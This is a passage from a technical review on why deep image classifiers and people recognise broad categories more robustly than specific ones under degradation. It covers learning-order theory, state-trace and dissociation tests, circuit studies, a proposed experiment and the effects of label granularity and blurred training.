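Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed mathematically how such an order can arise. They studied a network that learns to predict an item's properties from its name. The network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them.

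Canaries and salmon can both move, while oaks and roses both have roots. Canaries can also fly, salmon can swim, oaks have bark and roses have petals. Singular value decomposition splits a table of these items and properties into independent distinctions and gives each a strength, s. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, because it accounts for properties of all four items. The distinction between canaries and salmon has a strength of 1.

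The network starts with very small weights, so it initially represents each distinction with a tiny strength, ε. The influence of each layer on the answer depends on the weights in the other layer, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The strength therefore increases slowly at first and then rapidly, and a stronger distinction takes off sooner. The time needed to learn it is approximately

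t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning speed. If ε is 0.001, the network takes 4.3τ to learn animals against plants and 6.9τ to learn canaries against salmon. With only one layer of weights, there is no such feedback, and the time is

t = τ × ln(s/ε)

The results are then 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so the broad distinction no longer comes first. Both the structure of the data and the depth of the network therefore contribute to the order.

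The theory applies less directly to photographs. In this model, the input only identifies an item, and the output contains the properties that items share. In an image classifier, the photographs share features, but the label "beagle" is as separate from "terrier" as it is from "teapot". A similar process is plausible because broad groups also account for large differences between photographs, but the theory's exact learning times don't apply to image classifiers.

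### Does an earlier layer mean a faster answer?

Standard classifiers send every image through all their layers, so they produce the coarse and fine answers at the same time. Being able to read "animal" halfway through saves time only if something uses that information without waiting for the last layer.

Eberhardt and colleagues tested whether people might make fast decisions this way. In the main experiment, 204 people saw each greyscale photograph for 50 ms and had half a second to decide whether it showed an animal. They were right 77.4% of the time. For each layer of a network, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the same task and measured how far each picture lay from the classifier's decision boundary. They compared these distances with the share of people who had classified each picture correctly.

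The networks' upper layers were more accurate than people, but they weren't the best match for people's decisions. In the version of VGG16 trained further on animals, the correlation with people's decisions peaked at 0.38 in the twelfth of 16 main layers, an intermediate but fairly late layer. It then fell, even as accuracy kept rising. The correlation between different samples of people was much higher, at 0.74.

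If people's quick answers came from intermediate stages of processing and slower ones from later stages, extra time should make their answers more like those of the network's upper layers. In a separate test with 77 people, doubling the time limit to one second raised accuracy from 74% to 84%. Agreement with the network increased slightly, but by about as much for intermediate layers as for upper ones. So the layers of these networks don't correspond neatly to successive moments of human recognition. The experiment also tested only broad categorisation, so it can't show whether people need deeper processing to recognise a species.

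Brain recordings measure timing more directly. According to the review *Understanding What We See*, superordinate information is available within 150 ms, and information about specific concepts only after about 200 ms. *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing* describes a study in which brain signals distinguished individual photographs best at around 100 ms, before more abstract categories emerged. These findings are compatible because brain signals can distinguish two photographs by brightness or position without the viewer having recognised the species in either.

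The order of learning doesn't determine the order of responses either. Saxe and colleagues point out that infants may learn broad distinctions first even though adults are faster at naming things at the basic level. Bird experts presumably learned "bird" long before the names of species, yet Tanaka and Taylor found that they can be just as fast at the subordinate level. In the mathematical model, a network with one layer of weights and a network with two can learn the distinctions in different orders and still end up giving identical answers.

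None of the three kinds of evidence shows which layers are best for classifying degraded pictures. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that probes on intermediate layers often did better than those near the output when test pictures differed systematically from the training pictures. The best layer for clear photographs may therefore not be the best for blurred ones. A researcher could test this by training coarse and fine probes on clear photographs at every layer, then applying them unchanged to blurred copies. Retraining the probes on blurred pictures would not test the same thing, because the probes could then learn cues that the original network never uses.

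## Does the gap reveal separate pathways or one shared representation?

A probe can show at which layer the broad category becomes readable, but not whether the network has a separate pathway for broad categories. A network without such a pathway can still have a large coarse-fine gap, and a short calculation gives the size of that gap.

### One measurement, two distances

In the earlier example of a network that measures a single quantity, two species lay 1 unit apart, while animals and vehicles lay 4 units apart. The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose two equally common classes lie a distance *s* apart, and degradation adds bell-curve error (also called Gaussian noise) with a standard deviation of σ. A rule that splits the classes at the midpoint fails only when the error pushes a picture more than s/2 towards the other class. For a choice between two classes, therefore,

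accuracy = Φ(s / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. It is 50% when z is 0 and 98% when z is 2.

These are the results for the two distances in the example. Guessing gives 50% in both tasks.

| Noise (σ) | Animal or vehicle (s = 4) | One species or the other (s = 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
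| 1 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| 2 | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 14 points |

The gap grows to about 29 points, then shrinks as both accuracies approach chance. Finding the same rise and fall on increasingly blurred pictures would not be evidence of separate pathways, because the calculation produces this pattern while treating the two tasks identically except for the distance.

A real layer produces thousands of numbers for each picture instead of one. The formula still holds if the errors in those numbers are independent and equally large, with *s* as the straight-line distance between the class averages. Members of a broad group also differ in how far they lie from the boundary with another group. If one kind of animal lies 2.5 units from the boundary with vehicles and another lies 1.5, the network is 89% accurate on the first kind and 77% on the second when the noise is σ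 = 2. The network will therefore start to misclassify an animal that looks a little like a vehicle at a lower noise level.

The distances depend on the pictures and on what the network has learned, and broad groups don't have to be further apart. Sofer and colleagues reversed people's coarse advantage by choosing different scenes, which in effect swapped the two values of *s*.

### Plotting coarse accuracy against fine accuracy

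In this calculation, both accuracies depend only on σ, so each fine accuracy corresponds to exactly one coarse accuracy. Any degradation, whether blur, noise or low resolution, that lowers fine accuracy to 60% must also lower coarse accuracy to 84%. Coarse accuracy also can't fall below fine accuracy as long as the broad groups are further apart than the fine classes.

State-trace analysis, a method from psychology, can test whether a single quantity controls both coarse and fine accuracy. A researcher plots one point for each type and strength of degradation, with fine accuracy on the horizontal axis and coarse accuracy on the vertical axis. If a single quantity controls both, all the points lie on one rising curve. The researcher doesn't need to know the shape of the curve, the distances between classes or whether the errors are normally distributed. Correcting for chance doesn't affect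 the test, because it rescales the axes without changing the order of the points.

Two conditions with the same fine accuracy but clearly different coarse accuracy would help distinguish separate pathways from one shared representation. For example, a network might have 60% fine and 84% coarse accuracy under strong blur, but 60% and 70% under noise. With 1,000 pictures per condition, the sampling error on the 70% would be about 1.5 points, so chance could not explain the 14-point difference. Ashtiani and colleagues found a hint of this pattern in people. Participants' coarse advantage grew when they saw only low spatial frequencies, but did not grow measurably when phase noise increased. However, the study did not match the two degradations for fine accuracy.

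Even a clear departure from a single curve would not prove that the network has a pathway for broad categories. Imagine a layer that measures both outline and texture. The broad groups differ by 4 units in outline, and the species differ by 1 unit in texture. Blur mostly damages texture, while cutting the picture into blocks and shuffling them mostly damages outline:

| Degradation | Noise in outline | Noise in texture | Coarse accuracy | Fine accuracy |
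|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1 | 2 | 98% | 60% |
| Shuffled blocks | 4 | 0.5 | 69% | 84% |

Coarse recognition does better under blur than under shuffling, while fine recognition does better under shuffling. No single quantity could produce both results, yet the layer has no part reserved for broad categories. If the researcher had chosen broad groups that differ in texture and species that differ in outline, the pattern would have reversed. A state-trace plot can therefore rule out a single quantity, but it can't distinguish a pathway for a category level from one for a visual feature.

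### Double dissociation

Researchers who study brain damage use a related test. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria says a patient shows a strong single dissociation when they do much better on one task than on another. Two patients with opposite patterns form a double dissociation. For example, K.T. could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words, while W.B. could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists took such pairs as evidence for two routes in reading, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words.

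A researcher can create the equivalent of brain-damaged patients by removing different parts from copies of the same network. If most removals leave fine accuracy well below coarse accuracy, that is a single dissociation, but the distance account also predicts it because damage acts much like extra noise. A removal that left coarse accuracy below fine accuracy would be much more informative.

An apparent double dissociation can arise when two tasks depend in different ways on one shared resource, which Bullinaria calls a resource artefact. For example, if light damage leaves a network with 90% fine and 85% coarse accuracy, and heavy damage leaves it with 30% and 60%, the network does better on the fine task after light damage and better on the coarse task after heavy damage. But both accuracies are higher after light damage, so both results could lie on a single curve along which coarse accuracy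 rises with fine accuracy. A convincing double dissociation requires one removal to leave higher coarse accuracy but lower fine accuracy than another removal does.

Even then, the inference is not secure. Bullinaria credits Dunn and Kirsner (1988) with showing that a double dissociation does not generally imply separate modules. The cognitive scientist Chater agrees, but adds that a single dissociation can still be powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. The one-quantity model is such a class. It must be wrong if the broad groups are further apart and a removal still leaves coarse accuracy clearly below fine accuracy, though this doesn't identify what should replace it.

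### Broad categories in damaged reading networks

Early evidence from artificial networks comes from a model of reading. People with deep dyslexia, a disorder caused by brain damage, make errors of meaning such as reading "river" as "ocean". Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a network to turn written words into lists of meaning features, then removed some of its units and connections. After severe damage, the network could often still tell which broad category a word belonged to when it could no longer tell which word in that category it was. Image classifiers show the same pattern when they can still classify a degraded image of an eagle as a bird but not as an eagle, although in the reading study the network was damaged and the input was intact.

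Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, trace the semantic errors of damaged word-reading networks to several general properties of such networks. Each meaning is a pattern spread over many units, so removing a few units weakens performance gradually instead of deleting a word. The network also has attractors, which are stable patterns that its activity moves towards after it sees a word. Words with similar meanings have similar patterns, so a damaged network can easily settle into the pattern for a related word. These errors don't require a separate store of categories.

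Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, produced opposite reading deficits in one network. He sought to explain two patients: C.A.V., who read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, and P.W., who read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. As Bullinaria describes it, the network had learned 40 words. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, while removing connections to "clean-up" units, which help the meaning settle into a stable pattern, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

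Both the direct connections and the clean-up units helped process concrete and abstract words. The network relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words, because they had more meaning features, and more on the direct connections for abstract words. Random damage to either part could produce either deficit. A vision network might likewise process all categories with the same two sets of connections but rely more on one set for broad distinctions.

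Bullinaria accepts the result but disputes the label, because one could call the two damaged parts modules. Bullinaria claims that a large network whose parts all share the work produces only single dissociations. To show why, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 units in its middle layer on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which did not. Some items appeared 20 times as often as others. The network generally learned regular and frequent items first and lost them last. Training had pushed their output signals furthest past the threshold for a correct answer, so more damage was needed to bring the signals back across it.

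This works much like the distance account, except that the margin past the threshold plays the role of s/2. It also suggests that broad categories should survive damage better, since networks learn them early in training. However, frequency can override regularity. When irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones, the network learned them sooner and lost them less easily. Vision researchers would therefore have to check whether "animal" survives because it is broad or because the network has seen so many animals.

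Small networks can give misleading results. With only 30 units in the middle layer, a single connection often contributed more to an output than the sum of that output's inputs, because large positive and negative contributions cancelled out. Removing such a connection could change the answer drastically. Bullinaria warns that these changes can look like convincing double dissociations, and recommends using tens to hundreds of times more middle-layer units than the task requires.

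Some people with brain damage lose knowledge of living things but keep knowledge of nonliving things, or the reverse. Farah and McClelland proposed another way this can happen without a separate module for each category. Their model separates knowledge of what things look like from knowledge of what they do, and damage to one part can harm one category more than the other. This is a reason to be cautious about calling a set of units in a vision network an "animal pathway", since the units may detect fur or curved outlines.

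### A damaged vision network

In *A Neural Network Model of Visual Object Recognition Impairments after Brain Damage*, Davey, Frank and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pictures. They used 560 small greyscale images of animals, musical instruments, clothing and furniture. Each of these four broad categories had seven basic-level types, such as bird and fish for animals. One part of the model organised the images by appearance without using labels, and another turned the result into 32 outputs that jointly encoded the broad category and the basic-level type.

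The researchers removed connections either early, between the two parts, or late, within the part that handled meaning. They counted pictures for which the model still produced the correct specific answer, and others for which it got only the broad category right. Adding the two counts gives total coarse accuracy:

| Connections removed | Early damage: specific | Early damage: broad | Late damage: specific | Late damage: broad |
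|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 74% | 89% | 98% |
| 20% | 29% | 62% | 82% | 98% |
| 30% | 22% | 53% | 78% | 97% |
| 40% | 16% | 47% | 72% | 96% |
| 50% | 13% | 45% | 66% | 94% |

On a state-trace plot, all ten points lie on one rising curve, as expected if a single quantity controls both accuracies. But the test is weak because specific accuracy was at most 44% after early damage and at least 66% after late damage. Without overlap, two different curves, one for each kind of damage, could also fit the points. Lighter early damage and heavier late damage would fill in the range between 44% and 66%.

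Davey and colleagues conclude that broad information survived better than basic-level information at every strength and location of damage. But their results for individual categories, which come from a second version of the model, include exceptions. With 40% of early connections removed, the average output error was higher at the broad level than at the basic level for musical instruments (0.63 versus 0.46) and clothing (0.49 versus 0.37). Animals showed the usual pattern, with an error of 0.21 at the broad level and 0.47 at the basic level.

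They attribute the general advantage to practice, because the outputs for a broad category are active more often in training and form stronger connections. This set had 140 pictures for each broad category and only 20 for each basic-level type. Visual similarity also mattered. Late damage harmed the broad label most for furniture, whose members look very different, while early damage caused more basic-level errors among animals and musical instruments, whose members look more alike. These differences fit the distance account better than a general pathway for broad categories.

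### Networks built with two routes

Other researchers have put separate routes into a network by design. In *Vision at A Glance* (2020), Ji, Zou and colleagues modelled the proposed fast and slow routes of human vision. FineNet has three convolutional layers with small filters and receives the full-colour picture. CoarseNet has two layers with much larger filters and receives a blurred greyscale copy. CoarseNet learns partly from the labels and partly by imitating FineNet:

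loss = α × label error + ((1 − α)/2) × ‖CoarseNet features − FineNet features‖²

with α set to 0.4. A third network then learns which CoarseNet features go with which FineNet features. When a picture is noisy, it holds the CoarseNet features fixed and adjusts the FineNet features step by step to match them.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, CoarseNet withstood three kinds of noise better than FineNet did, and linking the two made FineNet more robust. Blurring CoarseNet's input more strongly made the network more robust but less accurate. Both networks chose among the same ten labels, so "coarse" refers to the blurred input, not to broader categories, and blurring can help against noise even when the labels are equally specific.

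Ji and colleagues also ran a test on CIFAR-100 pictures in which the linking network used CoarseNet's features to retrieve the superclass, such as animal, and passed it to FineNet as a hint. The hint improved FineNet's performance. This resembles Bar's theory that a rough first guess guides slower analysis, but the researchers supplied the superclasses and chose where the hint would go, so the network did not discover this division of labour.

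*A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* (Méndez, Celeghin and colleagues, 2022) models part of the disputed "low road" for emotion. The network imitates three types of signal from the eye and the three layers of the superior colliculus that receive them. It learned to classify facial expressions, and its accuracy on neutral, happy and sad faces was above chance but imperfect. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex perform similarly, averaging about 70% correct in two-way choices between expressions.

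The model responded mainly to low spatial frequencies, even when shown striped patterns that were not in its training data. Méndez and colleagues call this tuning spontaneous, but they had already limited the model's input from the cells that carry fine detail, as in the real colliculus. The result suggests that the colliculus could support some recognition of emotion. The test did not compare category levels, so it does not show that broad categories are processed by a separate pathway.

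A much cruder simulation gave the opposite result for faces. In *Can the Outputs of LGN Y-Cells Support Emotion Recognition?*, De Cesarei and Codispoti (2015) summarised the contrast in each picture with a single number that approximates the output of some magnocellular cells. A classifier using that number performed at chance in telling fearful from neutral faces, but distinguished animals from people with 59% accuracy, or 62% when only low frequencies remained. A single number doesn't record where anything is in the picture, which may explain why this classifier failed on faces while the colliculus model succeeded. The result also means that a signal with no category pathway can weakly support a coarse distinction while failing at a subtler one.

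In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) added a shortcut to VGG-16, an ordinary image classifier. The shortcut carries signals from early layers directly to a module that also receives the output of the last visual layer and rates how pleasant a picture is, from 1 to 9. The researchers left VGG-16's own weights unchanged and trained the shortcut and the module on emotional pictures. They then paired stripes at one angle with unpleasant pictures and stripes at another angle with pleasant ones. After this training, the network rated the two stripe patterns differently even without the pictures, and it also responded to stripes at angles it had not seen before.

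The stripes are simple enough for early layers to represent, so the shortcut may have helped the network learn the association. To measure its contribution, a researcher would have to compare networks with and without it. Even if the shortcut helped a lot, that result would apply to learning pleasantness, not to the difference between recognizing animals and recognizing eagles.

These designs show that two routes can work together in one network, but not that ordinary training produces such routes, because the designers chose which layers to connect, what input each route received and sometimes what each learned. Ordinary training rewards a higher probability for the correct label, whether or not the network separates the two levels, and a shared set of features may be the easiest way to achieve that. Two-route networks are still useful for testing methods of finding pathways, since a method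 that misses a deliberately built pathway is unlikely to find one that emerged in training.

### Looking for pathways in ordinary networks

Many ordinary networks do have connections that a separate route could use. In ResNets and transformers, each block of layers adds its result to a running total:

new total = old total + output of the block

Whatever an early block adds can therefore reach the final layer directly, unless a later block cancels it. Researchers try to find which of these connections a network needs for a particular task, and they call the resulting set a circuit.

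Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for circuits in two vision transformers, one of them a version of CLIP. For each class, they used software to make copies of 128 photographs with the object replaced by plausible background. They then replaced the signal from each original photograph with the signal from its copy, one connection at a time. If the score for the class barely changed, they left that connection out of the circuit. In the standard transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on a circuit's class.

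They compared circuits by the share of connections they had in common:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which was closest to those for rifles. The overlap between the corgi circuits could come from a pathway for dogs, but also from features that dogs share, such as fur and ears. There was less sign of a pathway for animals in general, because a corgi circuit overlapped far less with the circuit for tench, a fish, than with those for other dogs.

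Circuits for the same class also varied when Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs. Their overlap was only 0.6 to 0.8, and 34.5% of all connections appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. A researcher who found somewhat different circuits for "animal" and "bald eagle" would therefore need to check that they differed more than circuits from two searches for the same label do.

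In another test, the researchers searched for circuits that distinguish pairs of classes. Most of the connections they found had also appeared in the circuits for both classes in the pair. Many pairs combined different broad categories, such as a fish and a church, so the result suggests that the network uses the same connections to make broad distinctions and to recognise specific things. This evidence is weak because the comparison pooled the connections from many searches for each class, which makes overlap more likely.

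The same method did find what looks like a separate pathway for written words. CLIP may label a photograph of a dog "church" if someone adds that word to it. When Żukowska and colleagues weakened the text signal along the circuit they had found, such attacks with large text succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 39.1%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and weakening other connections was much less effective. If CLIP handled broad categories as separately as it handles written words, a similar experiment should be able to detect that separation.

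Circuits may also represent visual features instead of categories. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi started from the units that responded most strongly to a picture. They silenced each one and recorded which units in the next layer became less active. They kept a connection only if both units also responded strongly to many of the same pictures. For one photograph of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. A circuit for a peacock followed its blue colour through several layers.

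If this is typical, the evidence for a broad category may be spread over many circuits that also support other categories. A sky circuit could support "bird" in one photograph and "aeroplane" in another. Removing it might harm coarse recognition on a particular set of pictures, but that would show that the network uses sky as a background cue, not that the circuit is a pathway for broad categories.

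In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that depend less on the choice of example pictures. They repeated the search 1,000 times, leaving out each picture with a probability of 60%, and kept only the units that the search selected almost every time. With high confidence, adding, removing or replacing one example leaves these units in the circuit.

Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. The full ResNet-101 labelled 57% of the pictures correctly. When they switched off everything outside the circuit for each picture's class, leaving about 42% of the units, accuracy rose to 92%. The circuits may exclude misleading signals, or they may just be biased towards their own class. The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled everything "crocodile"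 would score 100%. To rule out such a bias, a researcher would have to run the same circuit on pictures of other classes and count its false alarms.

None of these circuit studies removed a coarse circuit and a fine circuit separately and measured coarse and fine accuracy after each removal. A limited literature search found no other study that did this on ordinary or degraded photographs. Davey and colleagues came closest with their damaged network, but they removed connections at random within each part of the model.

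### An experiment that could decide the question

The experiment would need a fine score that does not depend on getting the broad category right. With exact labels, removing a coarse pathway would lower both scores, because an eagle that the network calls a truck is wrong at both levels. The network's output probabilities offer a solution:

p(bald eagle) = p(bird) × p(bald eagle, given that it is a bird)

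A researcher can score the coarse choice with the first factor and the choice among birds with the second. Either factor can then change while the other stays the same. Both tests should have the same number of options, and d′ would show whether removing part of the network has only made it favour one answer.

To find the circuits, the researcher could adapt the replacement method used by Żukowska and colleagues. The replacement signal would come from a picture in another broad group, such as a truck, for the coarse circuit, and from a picture of another bird for the fine circuit. The researcher should search for the circuits using half of the species and test them on the other half, because a real pathway for birds should also work for species that weren't used to find it.

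The next step is to remove each circuit by replacing its signals with their average over all pictures, because setting them to zero could send the rest of the network signals unlike any it normally receives. For comparison, the researcher would remove equally large random sets of connections from the same layers. Removing 10%, 20% and larger shares of each circuit would produce enough points for a state-trace plot.

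The choice of pictures matters as much as the removals. In one set, the broad groups should look further apart than the species, as usual. In another, the species should look further apart than the broad groups, according to a simple measure of edges and colours that doesn't come from the network. The main explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Remove the coarse circuit | Remove the fine circuit | Same removals on the reversed set |
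|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways for category levels | Mainly coarse recognition falls | Mainly fine recognition falls | Same pattern |
| Separate pathways for visual features | Mainly coarse recognition falls | Mainly fine recognition falls | Pattern reverses |
| One shared representation | Both fall, fine recognition sooner | Both fall, fine recognition sooner | Both fall, coarse recognition sooner |

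The first two explanations predict the same result on ordinary pictures, so without the reversed set, researchers could easily mistake an outline detector for a pathway that handles broad categories.

A further test would run the network on a blurred photograph of an eagle but give the coarse circuit the signals it produces for the clear photograph. If the circuit is a separate pathway, this should restore the answer "bird" without making the species much easier to identify. Giving the fine circuit its clear signals should restore the species without doing much to restore "bird". If either replacement restores both answers, the circuits share much of the information that blur removes.

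The researcher should also test the method on a network built with one route for broad groups and another for species, where it should find both routes. Another test is to use random groups that mix dogs, kettles and bridges, for which it should find no pathway. Since circuits vary between searches, the researcher should repeat the experiment with different pictures and with several networks trained from different random starting weights.

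The result may well fall between separate pathways and one shared representation. Removing the coarse circuit might lower d′ by 60% for broad groups and by 40% for species. The circuit would then be somewhat specialised, but an engineer could not repair it or switch it off without affecting species recognition. Reporting both losses would be more useful than deciding whether to call the circuit a pathway.

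## How does training change the gap?

Switching off parts of a trained network shows what its answers depend on, and changing its training can show where that dependence comes from. If two networks with the same architecture are tested on the same blurred photographs and one has a larger coarse-fine gap, neither the architecture nor the lost image information can fully explain the gap. Researchers have varied the labels and the sharpness of the training pictures. Most wanted more robust networks or better models of human vision, so few tested both coarse and fine classification on degraded pictures.

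### Broad labels before narrow ones

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, scored both fine (basic-level) and coarse (superordinate) classification. They trained small convolutional networks of identical design on 30 basic-level categories, such as banana and minivan, grouped into 10 superordinate categories, such as fruit and vehicle. One network learned only the basic labels and another only the superordinate labels. Two more learned both sets, in opposite orders.

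To get both answers from every network, the researchers averaged the activity of the last convolutional layer over the training pictures in each category. They then assigned each test picture to the category whose average best matched the activity it produced. The test used 467 photographs at several strengths of blur, noise and other changes.

The network that learned superordinate labels first and basic labels second did best on blurred and noisy pictures, at both levels. Ahn and colleagues plot the accuracies and also fit a curve to each one, which makes it possible to estimate the gap. For blur and the network trained only on basic labels, the curves are:

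log-odds of a correct superordinate answer = 3.84 − 1.40 × blur level

log-odds of a correct basic answer = 2.44 − 1.23 × blur level

At blur level 3, these give accuracies of 41% and 22%. The table shows measured accuracy on clear pictures and estimated accuracy on blurred ones, with gaps corrected for chance.

| Labels in training | Clear: superordinate / basic | Gap | Blurred: superordinate / basic | Gap |
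|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 85% / 80% | 0.04 | 41% / 22% | 0.15 |
| Superordinate only | 89% / 66% | 0.23 | 46% / 14% | 0.29 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 91% / 78% | 0.13 | 63% / 28% | 0.34 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 90% / 81% | 0.09 | 75% / 39% | 0.35 |

Changing only the labels and their order more than doubled the estimated gap on blurred pictures, from 0.15 to 0.35. The estimates are rough, since they describe a picture of typical difficulty, and the curves for blur and noise imply different accuracies for the same network on clear pictures (98% and 90% at the superordinate level). Choosing among 30 categories is harder than choosing among 10, but this was true for all four networks, so it can't easily explain why their gaps differ.

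The network trained on superordinate labels first had the largest gap, even though it also had the best basic-level accuracy under blur, because its superordinate accuracy improved even more. If stronger blur reduced its basic-level accuracy to 22%, its superordinate accuracy would still be about 55%, compared with 41% for the network trained only on basic labels.

Superordinate labels alone were less useful. At noise level 3, the same calculation gives superordinate accuracy of about 41% for the network trained only on these labels and 50% for the network trained without them. Learning to tell bananas from lemons may produce features that also help to recognise fruit in a noisy picture, whereas a network trained only on superordinate labels can rely on cruder cues.

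It is less clear what changed inside the networks. Ahn and colleagues measured how well each network's activity separated the categories when it was shown clear pictures, and found no significant differences between the networks at either level. With only 10 superordinate categories, they could have missed a moderate difference. Blur may also have shifted the activity less in some networks than in others, which a measurement on clear pictures would not detect.

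The networks with both sets of labels also went through two rounds of training. The experiment had no network that trained twice on the same labels, so extra training might account for part of the benefit. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* shows how much this can matter. In that study, AlexNet first learned 308 basic-level categories and then ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The correct label was among its top five answers for 82.14% of clear pictures, compared with 80.13% for a network trained only on the 1,000 labels.

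However, training on the 1,000 labels for twice as long raised the score to 81.16%, and training first on 305 random categories from the ImageNet tree raised it to 81.17%. So about half of the improvement came from something other than basic-level labels. Basic-level training alone reached 81.48%, and the rest of the gain came from reusing the last layer's weights, so that all the dog breeds, for example, started with the weights for "dog".

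The study didn't test the final network on degraded pictures or report its basic-level accuracy, so the gap can't be calculated. The network trained only on the 308 basic categories had a top-five accuracy of 81.31%, slightly below the final network's score on 1,000 labels. It was trained on only about half as many different pictures, but the comparison shows that a separate coarse classifier isn't necessarily more accurate than a fine one.

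Coarse labels can also change how a network organises images. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on between 2 and 64 classes, made by dividing ImageNet according to the main differences in an existing network's activity. A network trained on four classes placed those classes further apart than the existing network did. A network trained on eight classes matched people's judgements of which objects are similar better than a network trained on 1,000 classes did. Greater distances between broad classes could make them more resistant to blur, but this remains a prediction because the study focused on similarity to people and brains and reports neither coarse nor fine accuracy on degraded images.

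### When fine labels help coarse recognition

An ordinary classifier learns broad distinctions even if all its labels are narrow. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* splits this loss into two parts:

fine loss = coarse loss + within-group loss

For a photograph of a bald eagle, the parts are

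−ln p(bald eagle) = −ln p(bird) − ln p(bald eagle, given that it is a bird)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.30 to bald eagle, 0.20 to other birds and 0.50 to everything else. The coarse loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69, the within-group loss is −ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.51, and the fine loss is 1.20. If the network then moves 0.20 from "truck" to "vulture", the coarse loss falls to 0.36 but the within-group loss rises to 0.85, so the fine loss is still 1.20.

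Training on exact labels therefore gives no direct credit for near misses. If a network still confuses eagles with vultures more often than with trucks, the cause must be what the pictures share and which features the network has learned. The split also applies to any grouping, including one that puts eagles with kettles, so it can't by itself explain why networks do better on real groups than on random ones.

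Learning to distinguish classes within a group can help or harm coarse recognition. To separate cats from dogs, a network needs a boundary that doesn't help it separate animals from vehicles. The researchers call this boundary redundancy. When redundancy was high, fine labels never improved the coarse accuracy of their small networks. Redundancy was low when the coarse groups mixed animals and vehicles, and fine labels then consistently helped. At intermediate levels, fine labels helped only when there were few training pictures.

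*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) had found a more general benefit. Training with fine labels raised accuracy at telling animals from vehicles from 98.42% to 99.20%, which roughly halved the errors, and accuracy at telling fruit from vegetables from 89.65% to 93.15%. Fine labels made almost no difference for 20 broad groups in CIFAR-100 (85.04% against 85.05%). The network that sorted animals from vehicles had 11.1 million weights for 50,000 training pictures, far more weights per picture than most networks in the later study. Its size may explain why fine labels helped even though the redundancy was high.

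Both studies measured coarse accuracy on clear pictures but left out the matching fine accuracy, so the gap can't be calculated from them, even without degradation. The benefit also may not carry over to blurred pictures. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* attributes it to rarer features, and if those are small markings, blur may remove them first.

The split does suggest a direct test. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* proposes multiplying the within-group loss by a number β between 0 and 1:

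loss = coarse loss + β × within-group loss

At β = 1 this is ordinary fine training, and at β = 0 only the broad label counts. Between these values, moving probability from "truck" to "vulture" would reduce the loss. Training several networks with different values of β and scoring their coarse and fine predictions on blurred copies of the same pictures would show how far this reward alone can widen the gap.

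### From blurred to clear pictures

Babies' vision is blurred at birth and sharpens over the first months and years. Several teams have asked whether a network trained first on blurred pictures would learn to use low frequencies and keep using them.

Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, trained three copies of MobileNet, a convolutional network, on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The first trained only on ordinary photographs. The second started with heavily blurred photographs and switched completely to sharper ones every 100 epochs. The third followed a similar schedule but kept some of the blurrier photographs at every stage, and half of its photographs were still blurred at the end.

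The second network's accuracy on the blurriest photographs fell to 0% as soon as it moved on to sharper ones. Only the network that kept blurred pictures in its training reached 32%. The table compares that network with the ordinary one, with the frequency limits converted to cycles across the picture.

| Detail left in the test picture | Ordinary training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 cycles | 0% | 32% |
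| Up to 18 cycles | 21% | 48% |
| Up to 30 cycles | 36% | 50% |
| Up to 48 cycles | 48% | 51% |
| Everything | 60% | 51% |

Mixed training lowered fine accuracy on clear photographs by nine points. Avberšek and colleagues did not report coarse accuracy, which they could have calculated by grouping the same answers into broad categories, so the gap between coarse and fine accuracy remains unknown.

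Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, found the same forgetting with objects but not with faces. They trained AlexNet on images with a blur of 8 pixels, then 4, 2, 1 and none. With objects, its accuracy on the most blurred images was 19.2% after the first stage and 0.37% after the second, where chance is 0.1%. A network trained in the same way to recognise 395 celebrities still recognised blurred faces well at the end of training.

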